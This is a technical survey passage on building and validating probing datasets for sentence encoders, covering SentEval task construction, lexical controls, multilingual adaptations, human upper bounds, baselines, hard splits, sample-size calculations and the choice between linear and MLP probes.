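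For Tense, SubjNum and ObjNum, the label is the parser's tag for one word: NN for a singular noun, NNS for a plural noun, VBD for a past-tense verb, and VBP or VBZ for a present-tense verb. Conneau and colleagues call these tasks semantic. They argue that an encoder that treats words as unanalysed units has no access to the "-ed" in "waited", so it must rely on what the sentence denotes, such as an event in the past. They concede that the boundary between syntactic and semantic tasks is somewhat arbitrary. Their argument applies less well to newer models, which split words into pieces and so often have access to the ending.

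### Which shortcuts the controls block

Long sentences tend to have deep parse trees, so a probe could do well on TreeDepth just by recovering the sentence's length from the vector. Conneau and colleagues therefore selected the sentences in such a way that depth and length no longer correlate. Ideally, knowing the length would not change the probability of any depth:

P(depth | length) = P(depth)

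They also trained a linear classifier on sentence length alone. It scored 18.1 per cent on TreeDepth, while always choosing the most common depth scores 17.9 per cent, so sentence length barely helped to predict depth.

The length classifier did better on two tasks for which Conneau and colleagues mention no length control. It scored 56.5 per cent on Tense, where guessing gives 50, and 9.3 on TopConst, where guessing gives 5. The Tense result may be because present-tense sentences in novels are mostly dialogue, which tends to have shorter sentences than narration. Length predicts the labels only weakly, but an encoder that preserves length well could still score higher because of it.

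Conneau and colleagues describe all ten datasets as balanced, with the same number of examples in each class, which prevents a probe from scoring well by favouring the most common answer. TreeDepth is an exception. Always choosing its most common class scores 17.9 per cent, whereas eight equal classes would give 12.5 per cent. The builders probably had to compromise because long sentences with shallow trees and short sentences with deep trees are both rare.

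Tasks with altered sentences need other controls, because the alteration can leave traces unrelated to the property being tested. BShift lacks such a control, and its swaps create unlikely word pairs, such as "new was" in "This new was information". A simple classifier based on single words scored 49.5 per cent on BShift, but one that also used word pairs scored 63.8.

In SOMO, Conneau and colleagues tried to prevent this by matching the frequency of the new word pairs to that of the original ones. They also replaced nouns only with nouns and verbs only with verbs, so that the change would rarely break the grammar.

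CoordInv controls for the length of the two clauses. If writers usually put the shorter clause first, a long first clause would suggest that someone had reversed the order. The conjunction stays in the middle, so its position doesn't show whether the clauses were swapped. In the example in the table, the clause about memories originally came first, and "but" joins the two clauses in either order.

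Neither SOMO nor CoordInv includes the same sentence in both its intact and its altered form. Conneau and colleagues do not explain this rule, but without it, a probe could memorise an intact sentence from the training data and use it to identify the altered version in the test data.

### From raw text to a subject-number dataset

Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska built datasets for Polish and English on the model of Conneau and colleagues, and Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska (2019), in *Empirical Linguistic Study of Sentence Embeddings*, describe the selection rules in more detail. To see how these rules work for subject number, take seven invented sentences from a novel:

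- Wait!
- The cats slept on the warm bricks.
- My brother has never liked the sea.
- Close the door before the rain comes in.
- By morning the cats had knocked over the lamp.
- The soldiers outside the gate began to sing.
- A letter arrived for you this morning.

Conneau and colleagues set a minimum length of five words, which excludes "Wait!" A parser then finds the main verb of each remaining sentence and the noun that is its subject. The builders discard the command to close the door because its main verb has no subject ("rain" belongs to the subordinate clause). The parser's tags provide the labels for the other five sentences. "Cats" and "soldiers" are plural, and "brother" and "letter" are singular.

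Suppose the builders divided the sentences at random, and the sentence about the sleeping cats ended up in the training set and the one about the cats with the lamp in the test set. During training, the probe could learn to answer "plural" whenever the vector shows that the sentence contains "cats". It would then get the lamp sentence right without any information about which word is the subject.

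To prevent this, all sentences with the same subject word go into the same set. Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska use "cats" as their example. If one of the two sentences with that subject is in the training set, the other must be too. The test set then contains only subjects that were not in the training set.

Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska also discard the most and least frequent target words, and they limit the number of sentences per target word so that common nouns do not dominate the data. With a limit of one, the lamp sentence drops out. They then balance the classes, which in this case are already equal:

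| Set | Sentence | Subject word | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The cats slept on the warm bricks. | cats | plural |
| Training | My brother has never liked the sea. | brother | singular |
| Test | The soldiers outside the gate began to sing. | soldiers | plural |
| Test | A letter arrived for you this morning. | letter | singular |

The subject word serves only to divide the data, and the probe does not receive it.

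The rule does not block every lexical cue. It leaves the other words in the sentence uncontrolled, and it applies only to whole word forms, so endings can carry over from training to test. *RuSentEval* (2021), which presents probing tasks for Russian, also compares classifiers on the English data of Conneau and colleagues. A classifier using character-based counts scored 80.5 per cent on SubjNum and 85.0 on Tense, while one using averaged word vectors scored 72.8 and 74.7. The character-based counts presumably helped the classifier recognise endings such as "-s" and "-ed" on words it had never seen.

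### Labels from annotated corpora and word lists

Dataset builders can avoid depending on a parser by using a treebank, a corpus in which people have annotated the grammatical structure. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) turns existing annotated corpora into eight kinds of probing task. Five use OntoNotes, which is annotated for parts of speech, phrases, named entities, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The labels for grammatical relations come from the English Web Treebank.

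In edge probing, the probe receives the vectors for one or two marked stretches of text and must label the stretch or the relation between the two. In "Atmosphere is always fun", with "Atmosphere" and "fun" marked, the correct label is "nominal subject". The probe does not have to find the relevant words, so edge probing isolates the labelling step more strictly than SubjNum does. But it requires a vector for each word, so it doesn't work for an encoder that produces only one vector per sentence.

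Reusing existing annotation takes little work, but how much exists depends on what was labelled for earlier projects. Tenney and colleagues had about 2.1 million training words for part of speech from OntoNotes. They had only about 1,800 training pairs and 379 test pairs for hard pronoun problems like "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy". The 95 per cent confidence interval on that task was about 3 points either way, and 6 for the larger BERT model.

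Annotators mark the relations that are present in a text, so dataset builders may also have to supply the negative examples. OntoNotes, for example, records which expressions corefer but not which don't. Tenney and colleagues therefore treated all remaining pairs of annotated expressions as negative examples.

They kept the OntoNotes labels unchanged and measured the effect of lexical cues by training the same kind of probe on word vectors that do not reflect context. For named entities, these vectors gave an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 90.9 with BERT-base, and the contextual vectors gave at most 96.2. For semantic roles, the figures were 75.4 and 91.3. An entity's name evidently indicates most of its type, while its role depends much more on the rest of the sentence. This approach leaves the text unaltered, but readers need to know the baseline to interpret a high score.

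Labels for individual words also have to fit the units a model works with. In the example "I don't like pineapples", from Tenney and colleagues, the treebank has one unit for "pineapples", while a model may split it into "pinea" and "pples", and the two may also divide "don't" differently. Tenney and colleagues wrote an alignment procedure to transfer each label to the right pieces.

Word lists are another source. *LINSPECTOR* (Şahin, Vania and colleagues, 2020) presents probing tasks for word vectors in many languages. According to *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages* (Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych, 2020), it has 15 tasks, with data from three sources: UniMorph, a database of inflected word forms with their grammatical features; treebanks from Universal Dependencies, a project that annotates many languages under one scheme; and frequency lists from Wikipedia. *LINSPECTOR*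 uses only 10,000 examples per task and language (7,000 for training, 2,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing), and leaves out a task in any language that cannot supply that many.

A word list needs no parser, but it cannot resolve ambiguous forms such as "put". *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) includes ambiguous forms because the models can use context to interpret them. It leaves out some LINSPECTOR tasks, such as counting a word's grammatical tags, arguing that they test artificial stand-ins for grammatical features. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) still applies the counting task, along with a task on grammatical person, to models that process text as images. The two tasks can at least be compared across Arabic, Greek, Turkish, Spanish and Russian.

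### Sentences made to order

A builder who generates the sentences knows the labels in advance. In the 2016 proposal by Ettinger and colleagues, for example, the builder decides that the professor will be the one who recommends, then generates sentences in which this is true. The work lies in writing the grammar and vocabulary. *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*, by Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues, later presented a full system for generating large annotated sets of sentences that meet chosen syntactic, semantic and lexical constraints.

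Generating sentences from templates is the best way to separate features that tend to occur together in natural text. In novels, the subject and the other nouns are often both singular or both plural, but a generator can produce as many sentences with a singular subject and a plural object as with two plurals. The main drawback is that the generated sentences resemble each other, so a probe may succeed by learning the pattern of a template, as could have happened in the 2016 pilot.

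Work on grammaticality often uses generated data. BLiMP is a collection of machine-generated minimal pairs, in which two sentences differ in one small respect and only one of them is acceptable. *The Ignition Index* (2026) uses five BLiMP sets, ranging from regular plural agreement, which is easy, to restrictions on questions, which are hard. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) compares probes trained on synthetic data with probes trained on BLiMP, and also tests the BLiMP probes on other collections. The tests on other collections help show whether a probe has learned only BLiMP's templates, since such a probe should do badly on them.

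### Other languages

Conneau and colleagues expected their tasks to be relatively easy to extend to other languages, since a program generates the data. That is true only for languages with a good parser, which depends on hand annotation. Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska trained their Polish parser on a treebank of 22,000 sentences. They extracted data for nine tasks from a Polish-English parallel corpus of nearly four million sentence pairs, so that the texts in both languages would be similar in genre and complexity. They obtained 90,000 examples per task. For WC, they cut the word list from 1,000 to 750 to keep 100 training sentences per word. The datasets are public as *SCWAD-probing-data*.

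Polish grammar required other changes. Word order largely determines which phrase is the subject in English, but it is relatively free in Polish. Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska therefore replaced TopConst with TopDeps, where the task is to identify the main verb's grammatical relations, regardless of their order. For "She has starred with many leading actors", the answer is an auxiliary, a subject and an oblique (here, "with many leading actors"). They also added tasks on passive voice and sentence type.

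They dropped BShift, which swaps two neighbouring words, because the result is often still an acceptable sentence in Polish. They acknowledge that their evidence was thin, since they altered only one sentence in several ways and found that Polish speakers accepted most of the results, but the concern seems right. Eger and colleagues nevertheless kept BShift for Turkish, Russian and Georgian, partly because it needs no annotation. Where word order is flexible, some of their altered sentences are probably acceptable, so a low score may reflect poor labels rather than a poor encoder.

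The meaning of a label can change even if a task keeps its name. Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska classify "She has starred with many leading actors" as past, because Universal Dependencies gives the participle "starred" the feature "past". Conneau and colleagues label only VBD forms as past, which excludes participles. The only verb in this sentence with one of their three tags is "has", which is present, so their rule would not label the sentence past.

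Eger and colleagues did not use parsers for their three languages, because none existed for Georgian and they did not trust the quality of those for Turkish and Russian. They took the Turkish and Russian labels from Universal Dependencies and the Georgian labels from the Georgian National Corpus. The Georgian corpus has no information on grammatical links, so they had to omit subject number and the distance between subject and verb.

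They also devised a test for subject-verb agreement that needs very little annotation. They compiled a list of frequent verbs with their present-tense forms and searched Wikipedia for sentences that contained one of these forms. In half of the sentences, they replaced the verb with another of its forms, as in "They works together". However, Turkish and Georgian speakers often leave out the subject. Changing the verb from its "I" form to its "you" form may then only change who the sentence is about, and the label "disagree" would be wrong.

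Scarce data also made it harder to keep the controls. The Turkish subject-number set has 4,093 sentences, with five times as many in one class as in the other, and the Turkish set for subject-verb distance has only 1,642. For WC, Eger and colleagues reduced the list to 30 words. They also studied how the size of the training set affects the ranking of encoders. Ravishankar and colleagues, however, built sets of the original size from Wikipedia for Russian, French, German and Spanish.

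*RuSentEval* has 14 tasks, some of them specific to Russian, such as the gender of the subject and sentences without a personal subject. On subject number, averaged word vectors scored 96.2 per cent in Russian and 72.8 in English. The Russian score is probably higher because Russian marks number on adjectives and verbs as well as on nouns, so a probe can detect it from more words. Two tasks with the same name and similar construction may therefore differ a lot in difficulty, which makes it risky to compare an encoder's raw scores across languages.

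*Universal and Independent* (2022) notes that most probing tasks are for English, and that most tasks based on language structure concern morphology or syntax, in the tradition of Conneau and colleagues. Data for languages with few resources can still be annotated by hand. *LLM Probe* (2026) presents phrase pairs in English and Tigrinya with manually checked annotations, including parts of speech, though the dataset is meant to evaluate language models more generally.

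### Recent datasets and the role of language models

Much recent work reuses the 2018 data from Conneau and colleagues. For example, *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) trains linear probes on every layer of large language models, using the same tasks and the same 100,000 training sentences.

Conneau and colleagues took their probing sentences from the Toronto Book Corpus. They also trained one of their encoders, Skip-Thought, on that corpus, but kept the probing sentences out of its training data. Researchers who probe a finished model cannot do this. Tenney and colleagues report that BERT and the first GPT model were trained on the same corpus, so these models may have seen many of the original sentences. The books contain no labels for tense or number, but the labels in BShift, SOMO and CoordInv depend on whether a sentence has been altered, and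 a model that has memorised the original might register the change for that reason alone.

New text avoids this, at least for a while. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) takes English sentences from a 2026 shared task and labels them with a parser from spaCy, a widely used language-processing library. It labels five properties, including tense, subject number and object number, and uses 31,965 training examples. The object-number task excludes sentences without an object, but the other tasks keep them. The method is essentially the one used in 2018, with a newer parser.

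Language models could also produce labels that no parser provides. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) tests them on tasks that ordinary tools do not handle reliably, such as classifying the uses of "like" in conversation. The prompts resemble instructions for human annotators, and for one part-of-speech task they include the full tag set and many examples. If the models label accurately enough, researchers could build probing datasets for properties that have so far needed trained annotators.

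Labelling sentences with a language model and then probing the same model risks circularity. The model's vectors may well contain traces of its labelling mistakes, and a probe that reproduced those mistakes would be scored as correct. Conneau and colleagues suspected a similar problem with an encoder they had trained on the Stanford Parser's output. Using a different model for the labels would reduce the risk but not remove it, because models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes.

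*The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) used a language model to write multiple-choice questions about little-known languages, such as whether Iquito has tones. The language model extracted the facts from linguistics olympiad problems. A human annotator checked all 73 questions and had to rewrite some of the wrong options because they made the right answer too obvious. The model being tested answers the questions itself, so they test what it can report rather than what a probe can find in its vectors.

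## How are the labels and datasets checked?

A program chose and labelled the sentences, so nobody knew at first how many labels were wrong or how many "altered" sentences still read well. Conneau and colleagues had people judge a sample and ran simple baseline classifiers on every task. Later researchers added harder test sets and estimates of how much data a comparison needs.

### What people checked

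For all five tasks with parser-based labels, Conneau and colleagues based the human upper bound on the kind of check described earlier for Tense, in which one linguistically trained researcher inspected 200 random test sentences. For SentLen and WC, they set the bound at 100 per cent because a patient annotator could always find the answer.

The other three tasks need a different check. Their labels are right by construction, because they record which sentences the program altered, but people may not be able to see the alteration. Conneau and colleagues recruited judges in English-speaking countries through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and asked them which of 1,000 sentences per task were acceptable. To exclude careless judges, two of the researchers first annotated 200 sentences per task in a blind test and used the sentences on which they agreed as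 a control set. They counted only judges who had rated at least ten control sentences with at least 90 per cent accuracy.

The filter removed most of the judgments for two tasks. Conneau and colleagues had collected at least ten per sentence, but an average of 2.5 remained for SOMO and 2.9 for CoordInv, compared with 12 for BShift. They then took the majority vote on each sentence, and do not report how they broke ties, which can occur when two judges disagree. The filter also tends to keep people who agree with the researchers on clear cases, so the resulting bounds describe careful readers rather than average ones.

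Each bound is an estimate from a sample. For a share p in n sentences, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 84 per cent of 200 sentences correct, the margin of error is 5.1 points, so the true share could plausibly lie between 79 and 89 per cent.

| Task | Sentences judged | Human bound (per cent) | Margin (points) | Best encoder (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
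| TreeDepth | 200 | 84.0 | 5.1 | 63.8 |
| TopConst | 200 | 84.0 | 5.1 | 89.6 |
| Tense | 200 | 85.0 | 4.9 | 91.5 |
| SubjNum | 200 | 88.0 | 4.5 | 95.1 |
| ObjNum | 200 | 86.5 | 4.7 | 95.1 |
| BShift | 1,000 | 98.0 | 0.9 | 83.6 |
| SOMO | 1,000 | 81.2 | 2.4 | 73.6 |
| CoordInv | 1,000 | 85.0 | 2.2 | 76.2 |

The margins of error cover only sampling error. They don't include the judges' mistakes, and because only one linguist checked the parser's output, we can't tell how often a second would have disagreed.

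Someone who knows the language can find bad labels by reading even a few examples. *RuSentEval* gives two from earlier Russian versions of BShift, including a sentence meaning "Phaedra later hanged herself, and Theseus unraveled the truth", which is labeled as having wrong word order although the order is acceptable in Russian. *RuSentEval* therefore reverses words only in certain constructions, such as prepositional phrases, where the result is clearly wrong (roughly "He did not go school to today").

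### Why probes can beat the human bound

Parsers tend to make the same mistakes in the same kinds of sentences. A probe can learn these patterns from its 100,000 training labels, so it could score above the human bound. If the parser's mistakes were random, the bound would be a ceiling. No probe could predict the mistakes, so the best strategy would be to give the true answer every time, which on SubjNum would agree with the parser in about 88 per cent of sentences.

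Seq2Tree had an extra opportunity to learn the Stanford Parser's errors. Conneau and colleagues trained this encoder to write out the parser's tree for each sentence, and the same parser supplied the probing labels. Seq2Tree scored 95.1 per cent on SubjNum, well above the bound even with the margin of error added. The researchers say its high scores on the parser-labelled tasks are probably an artifact and conclude that it learned to mimic the parser's errors.

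A short calculation shows how much mimicry this would take. Let q be the share of correct labels and A the probe's accuracy. Even if the probe matches every correct label, it must also match at least

(A − q) / (1 − q)

of the wrong ones. For Seq2Tree on SubjNum this is (0.951 − 0.880) / 0.120, or 59 per cent of the parser's errors. With q at the top of its margin, 92.5 per cent, it is still 35 per cent.

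The calculation assumes that the checker counted wrong labels, but Conneau and colleagues say only that someone checked the annotation. A wrong parse can produce a right label. For example, if the parser picks the wrong noun as the subject but both nouns are singular, the label "singular" is still correct. If the checker counted such cases as errors, the bound is too low and there is less mimicry than the calculation suggests.

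Averaged word vectors score above the human bound on Tense, but the difference is within the margin of error, so it is much weaker evidence of mimicry.

On the tasks with altered sentences, a probe can exceed the bound for another reason. It may pick up a trace of the alteration that people don't notice, and the labels don't prevent it from scoring 100 per cent.

Wrong labels can also hide progress. A probe that predicted the true tense every time would score only about 85 per cent on Tense. In *RuSentEval*, linear probes on five multilingual transformers (the architecture behind current language models) scored between 87.3 and 89.1 per cent on English tense, about the same as probes on averaged word vectors scored in 2018. On Russian tense, the same models scored between 98.2 and 99.8 per cent. Errors in the English labels could plausibly explain the difference, though Russian verb forms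 may show tense more clearly. *RuSentEval* also left out sentences whose target word could belong to more than one part of speech, which removes some of the cases a parser would probably get wrong.

### Are the classes balanced?

TreeDepth is not the only task that casts doubt on the claim of Conneau and colleagues that their classes are balanced. With k equal classes, always giving the most common answer should score 100/k per cent, but their own baselines are higher on three tasks:

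| Task | Classes in the paper | Expected if balanced | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentLen | 6 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| WC | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| TreeDepth | 8 | 12.5 | 17.9 |

The released data partly explain the TreeDepth figure. Hugging Face's *Linguistic Probing Benchmark from SentEval*, a repackaged copy of the data, lists seven depths, from 5 to 11, whereas the paper describes eight. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) also count seven in *On the data requirements of probing*. Seven equal classes would give a baseline of 14.3 per cent, which accounts for about a third of the excess. If the reported baseline is right, the seven classes must also differ in size.

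The label lists do not explain the other two figures. SentLen has six labels, as the paper says. The paper describes the bins as equally wide, but *A State-Vector Framework for Dataset Effects* (2023) gives them as 5–8, 9–12, 13–16, 17–20, 21–25 and 26–28 words. Even so, a builder can draw equal numbers of sentences from bins of different widths. For WC, a baseline of 0.5 per cent would mean that one word is the answer for 50 of the 10,000 test sentences, instead of the 10 that even classes would give. Either the classes are uneven or the reported baselines are wrong. Counting the labels in the released files would show which.

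The excess is too small to change the main results, since the best encoders score far above these baselines. It matters more for a weak encoder, whose score may look better than chance when it isn't.

A builder can also enforce the balance. *Probing Multilingual Sentence Representations With X-Probe* (2019) samples equally many trees of each depth within every bin of sentence length, which balances the depths and removes their link to length. *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models* (2022) merges classes after finding an imbalance, leaving three classes each for length and depth and two for top constituents. The merged tasks are coarser, and their scores are not comparable with those from the original tasks. The paper also counts how often each label of one task occurs with each label of another, which could reveal, for example, that most plural subjects come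 from past-tense sentences.

### What baseline classifiers can find

A baseline classifier receives only a suspected cue, so a score above chance shows that the cue predicts the label. To test single words and word pairs as cues, Conneau and colleagues used Naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each word or pair as if they were independent. They gave more weight to words and pairs that are rare in the data as a whole.

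With 10,000 test sentences and two equal classes, chance alone can move a score by about one percentage point either way. The length classifier's 50.3 per cent on SubjNum is therefore not a concern, but its 56.5 per cent on Tense is.

Conneau and colleagues write that word pairs generally add little or nothing to single words, except on BShift. Their table shows two more exceptions. On TopConst, pairs raise the score from 41.9 to 53.0 per cent, a gain nearly as large as the one on BShift, probably because they carry more information about how a sentence begins, and hence about its first phrases. On CoordInv, the score rises from 50.5 to 55.7 per cent, presumably because swapping the clauses puts different words next to the conjunction. Word pairs therefore help slightly on a task meant to require understanding how two clauses relate.

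A dataset can pass these checks and still contain unwanted cues, because a baseline can detect only the cues it can represent. Naive Bayes, for example, treats "cats" and "dogs" as unrelated items, so it misses much of the information about grammatical number that averaged word vectors capture.

### Harder test sentences

Test sentences drawn at random resemble the training sentences, so a probe that relies on a shallow regularity can do well on both. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021), in *Test Harder than You Train*, trained probes on easy examples and tested them on hard ones. They give each example e a hardness score m(e), choose two thresholds and form

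D_easy = {e : m(e) < m₁} and D_hard = {e : m(e) > m₂}

In an extrapolation split, the probe is tested on examples outside the range of its training data. A low score could mean only that these examples are hard for any probe, so a control probe is trained on the full training set and tested on the same examples. The relevant evidence is the difference between the two probes' scores.

Kunz and Kuhlmann probed all layers of BERT on two tasks, part of speech and the grammatical relation between two linked words. When they measured difficulty by sentence length, they trained the probes on sentences of under 17 words and tested them on sentences of over 29. Length hardly mattered for part of speech, where the probe trained on short sentences was mostly one or two points worse than the control and never more than three.

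Much of what the probe learned from close pairs of linked words evidently did not carry over to distant pairs. When trained only on neighbouring words and tested on words at least five positions apart, it scored at most 46 per cent in any layer. Adding pairs two positions apart to the training set raised the maximum to 62 per cent, while the control reached up to 85 per cent.

Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude from such drops that there is no evidence the probe uses linguistic knowledge in the vectors. Their caution is justified, because the training set may have caused the drops. Some grammatical relations seldom hold between neighbouring words, and a probe can't learn a label from a handful of examples. The researchers did test the effect of a smaller training set, and found that using a random half of the data lowered the score by at most one point. But a random half still contains every kind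 of example, so this test doesn't rule out a shortage of examples for some relations.

*Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (2023), which studies hate speech detection, has a better test for this problem. It sets aside independent test data before making the hard split. Models trained on the hard split's training data did about as well on the independent data as models trained on a random split, so the hard split's training data were rich enough for learning the task. A researcher could run the same test with short grammatical links.

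The results also depend on how difficulty is measured. When Kunz and Kuhlmann defined hard examples as those that earlier probes had learned slowly, the control scored about as well as on ordinary test data, but the extrapolating probe's score fell sharply. It is hard to say what such a split tests. They prefer distance and certain statistical measures, such as whether a word has its most frequent part of speech, because these show clear differences and make it easy to see why an example is hard.

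Recent benchmarks in other fields apply the same ideas. *CellARC* (2025), a set of puzzles based on cellular automata (grids whose cells change by fixed rules), has two test sets of 1,000 puzzles each, one that matches the training data and one with the hardest cases. *Scientist World* (2026), which includes advice on testing AI systems that reproduce research, warns that a lower score on a much harder test set is not evidence for or against overfitting. It recommends trying an existing, sound method on both sets before choosing a split. Kunz and Kuhlmann's control probe partly addresses this problem, because both probes are tested on the same hard examples.

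### How many sentences are enough?

Probing datasets range from a few hundred examples to more than 100,000. Zhu and colleagues asked how many a researcher needs to tell two probing set-ups apart, such as the same probe on two encoders. Their method starts with a small pilot that gives two accuracies, R₁ and R₂. If each is within half their difference of the best accuracy its type of probe can reach, more data should not reverse the order. A standard result from learning theory then gives the number of training examples:

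n = 8 log(2|F| / δ) / (R₁ − R₂)²

Here |F| is the number of different probes that training could produce, and δ, set to 10⁻⁸, is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. In one pilot, BERT and a version damaged by training on scrambled text differed by 13.1 points on BShift, and the formula gave a recommended training set size of 22,263 sentences.

However, the recommended numbers are based on a mistake. A linear probe on BERT has 769 weights, each with 2³² possible values. Zhu and colleagues multiply 2³² by 769, but the weights vary independently, so |F| is 2³² to the power of 769. With this correction, the formula gives nearly eight million training sentences. The recommendations also vary widely with the pilot, from about 158,000 to 4.6 million for a single comparison.

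Their simulations do not depend on the formula and are more useful. They use McNemar's test, which considers only the sentences that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong. If n₁₀ sentences favour the first probe and n₀₁ the second, the test computes

χ² = (n₁₀ − n₀₁)² / (n₁₀ + n₀₁)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Zhu and colleagues drew many samples of test sentences and counted how often the test came out significant. This share is the statistical power, and they wanted at least 0.8.

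| Comparison | Task | Difference in pilots (points) | Test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and damaged BERT | BShift | 9 to 15 | 256 are enough |
| Linear and MLP probe on BERT | SentLen | 2.5 to 5 | 3,072 are enough |
| BERT and averaged GloVe word vectors | Tense | 1 to 5 | 1,024 are too few, 4,096 are enough |
| Linear and MLP probe on BERT | BShift | 1 to 2 | 16,384 are too few |

In the last case, Zhu and colleagues treat the two probes as equivalent and advise against collecting more data. A real but tiny difference would produce the same result, though it would seldom be worth collecting enough data to detect it.

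In the 2018 results for Tense, the French translation encoder beat its untrained version by 30 sentences out of 10,000. Under this test, that lead is significant only if one probe is right and the other wrong on fewer than 235 sentences. Each probe made more than 1,000 errors, so about nine-tenths of their errors would have to fall on the same sentences. Conneau and colleagues do not report the overlap, but one that large seems unlikely.

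A significance test on one test set also does not account for how the data were split. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which predicts from training data whether a language model will behave badly, repeated its analysis on 200 random splits. Its scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, with a median of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those splits held out whole models and datasets, so they differed more than random splits of 120,000 similar sentences would. But a single split could easily give a misleading result for a set as small as the 1,642 Turkish sentences on subject-verb distance.

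### A checklist for a new dataset

The cheap checks come first, because they may change which sentences people have to read.

1. Count the labels in the training, validation and test files separately, and publish the counts. Report the majority baseline from these counts.
2. Search for sentences and target words that appear in more than one file. Tabulate the labels against sentence length and against the labels of the other tasks.
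3. Have two people who know the language label a random sample without seeing the program's answers. For a margin of two points around 84 per cent, they need about 1,300 sentences. Record wrong labels separately from wrong parses, and report how often the two people agree.
4. Look for patterns in the wrong labels. If one construction causes many of them, correct the rule or drop the construction.
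5. For altered sentences, keep collecting judgments until each sentence has at least five from reliable judges. Remove alterations that most of them accept.
6. Train baselines on length, single words, word pairs and averaged word vectors. Investigate any score clearly above chance, and any score clearly below it.
7. Keep the hand-labelled sentences as a second test set. A probe that imitates the parser will lose accuracy there.
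8. Build a harder test set with one measure that readers can understand, and train a control probe on the full range of examples.
9. Run a pilot of the comparison that the dataset is meant to support, simulate its power, and choose the size of the test set accordingly.
10. Repeat the final experiment with several splits and random seeds, and publish the spread along with the average.

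## Should the probe be simple as well?

A simple task can be paired with a complex probe. Conneau and colleagues used an MLP for most of their tasks, while other researchers insist on linear probes, and this choice can affect scores as much as training the encoder does. On TreeDepth, the French translation encoder scores 51.7 per cent with an MLP probe and 45.7 with a linear one. The untrained version of the same encoder scores 46.2 with the MLP. Switching from the linear probe to the MLP therefore raises the trained encoder's score by 6.0 points, slightly more than the 5.5 points gained by training on about two million sentence pairs.

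### What each kind of probe can get wrong

The usual argument for linear probes is that they can compute little on their own. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema warned in 2018 that a more complex probe might infer features that the network doesn't use. Suppose an encoder's vectors record which parts of speech a sentence contains but nothing about its syntax tree. An MLP might learn from 100,000 training sentences which mixtures of conjunctions, pronouns and verbs tend to occur in sentences with deep trees. It would then do well on TreeDepth, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that the encoder had analysed the sentences' structure.

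Alain and Bengio gave a different reason for using a linear probe. They argued that a deep classifier has to produce a final representation that a linear classifier can easily use. This is convincing for the last layer of such a network. But a middle layer passes its vectors on to further non-linear layers, which can use information that no weighted sum would reveal. Saphra and Lopez objected in 2019 that training doesn't push most neural networks to make information linearly separable, so there is little reason to expect it.

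A linear probe can miss a property that a vector encodes. Suppose two entries of the vector, a and b, are each either 1 or −1, and a sentence has the property exactly when the two are equal. A linear probe computes w₁a + w₂b + c, which should be positive when the sentence has the property and negative when it doesn't. The totals for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) should both be positive, and they add up to 2c, so c must be positive. The totals for (1, −1) and (−1, 1) should both be negative, but they also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. No choice of weights can meet both conditions, but an MLP can learn to compute the product ab, which is positive exactly when the two entries are equal.

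The six-point gap on TreeDepth could mean either that the encoder stores depth in a form that a weighted sum can't extract, or that the MLP computes depth from other information.

### Testing a probe with random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. They trained probes to predict the part of speech of a word from its ELMo vector, using 39,832 sentences from a hand-annotated corpus and 45 tags. They then built a second version of the task, the control task:

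1. For each word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random. "Cat" might get the tag for adverbs.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that same tag, whatever the sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same vectors to predict the random tags.
4. Test it on new sentences. The probe can succeed only by recognising the word from its vector and recalling the tag it memorised for that word.
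5. Subtract the accuracy on the random tags from the accuracy on the real ones. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (per cent) | Random tags (per cent) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 97.2 − 80.6 = 16.6 |

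The large MLP beats the linear probe by a tenth of a point on the real tags, and it can also memorise an arbitrary tag for most words. Hewitt and Liang suggest that its greater capacity may explain the small gain. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced accuracy, so they consider probes with hundreds of hidden units needlessly large. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not help here. A moderate amount slightly lowered the large MLP's selectivity, to 4.1.

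The choice is harder for syntax. In dependency edge prediction, the probe must find the word that a given word depends on. The control task draws one of three rules for each word in the vocabulary: attach it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of vectors, scored 89.0 per cent on the real links and 82.4 on the random rules, a selectivity of 6.6. An MLP with one hidden layer scored 92.3 and 93.0, so it was better at the meaningless task. With two hidden layers, the scores were 93.9 and 92.0. (The running text of the paper gives the bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7 without regularisation, but the results table lists that figure for training with dropout.)

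The MLPs are 3.3 to 4.9 points more accurate than the bilinear probe on the real links. Hewitt and Liang infer that a bilinear function cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntactic trees, and accept that a researcher might choose an MLP for that reason.

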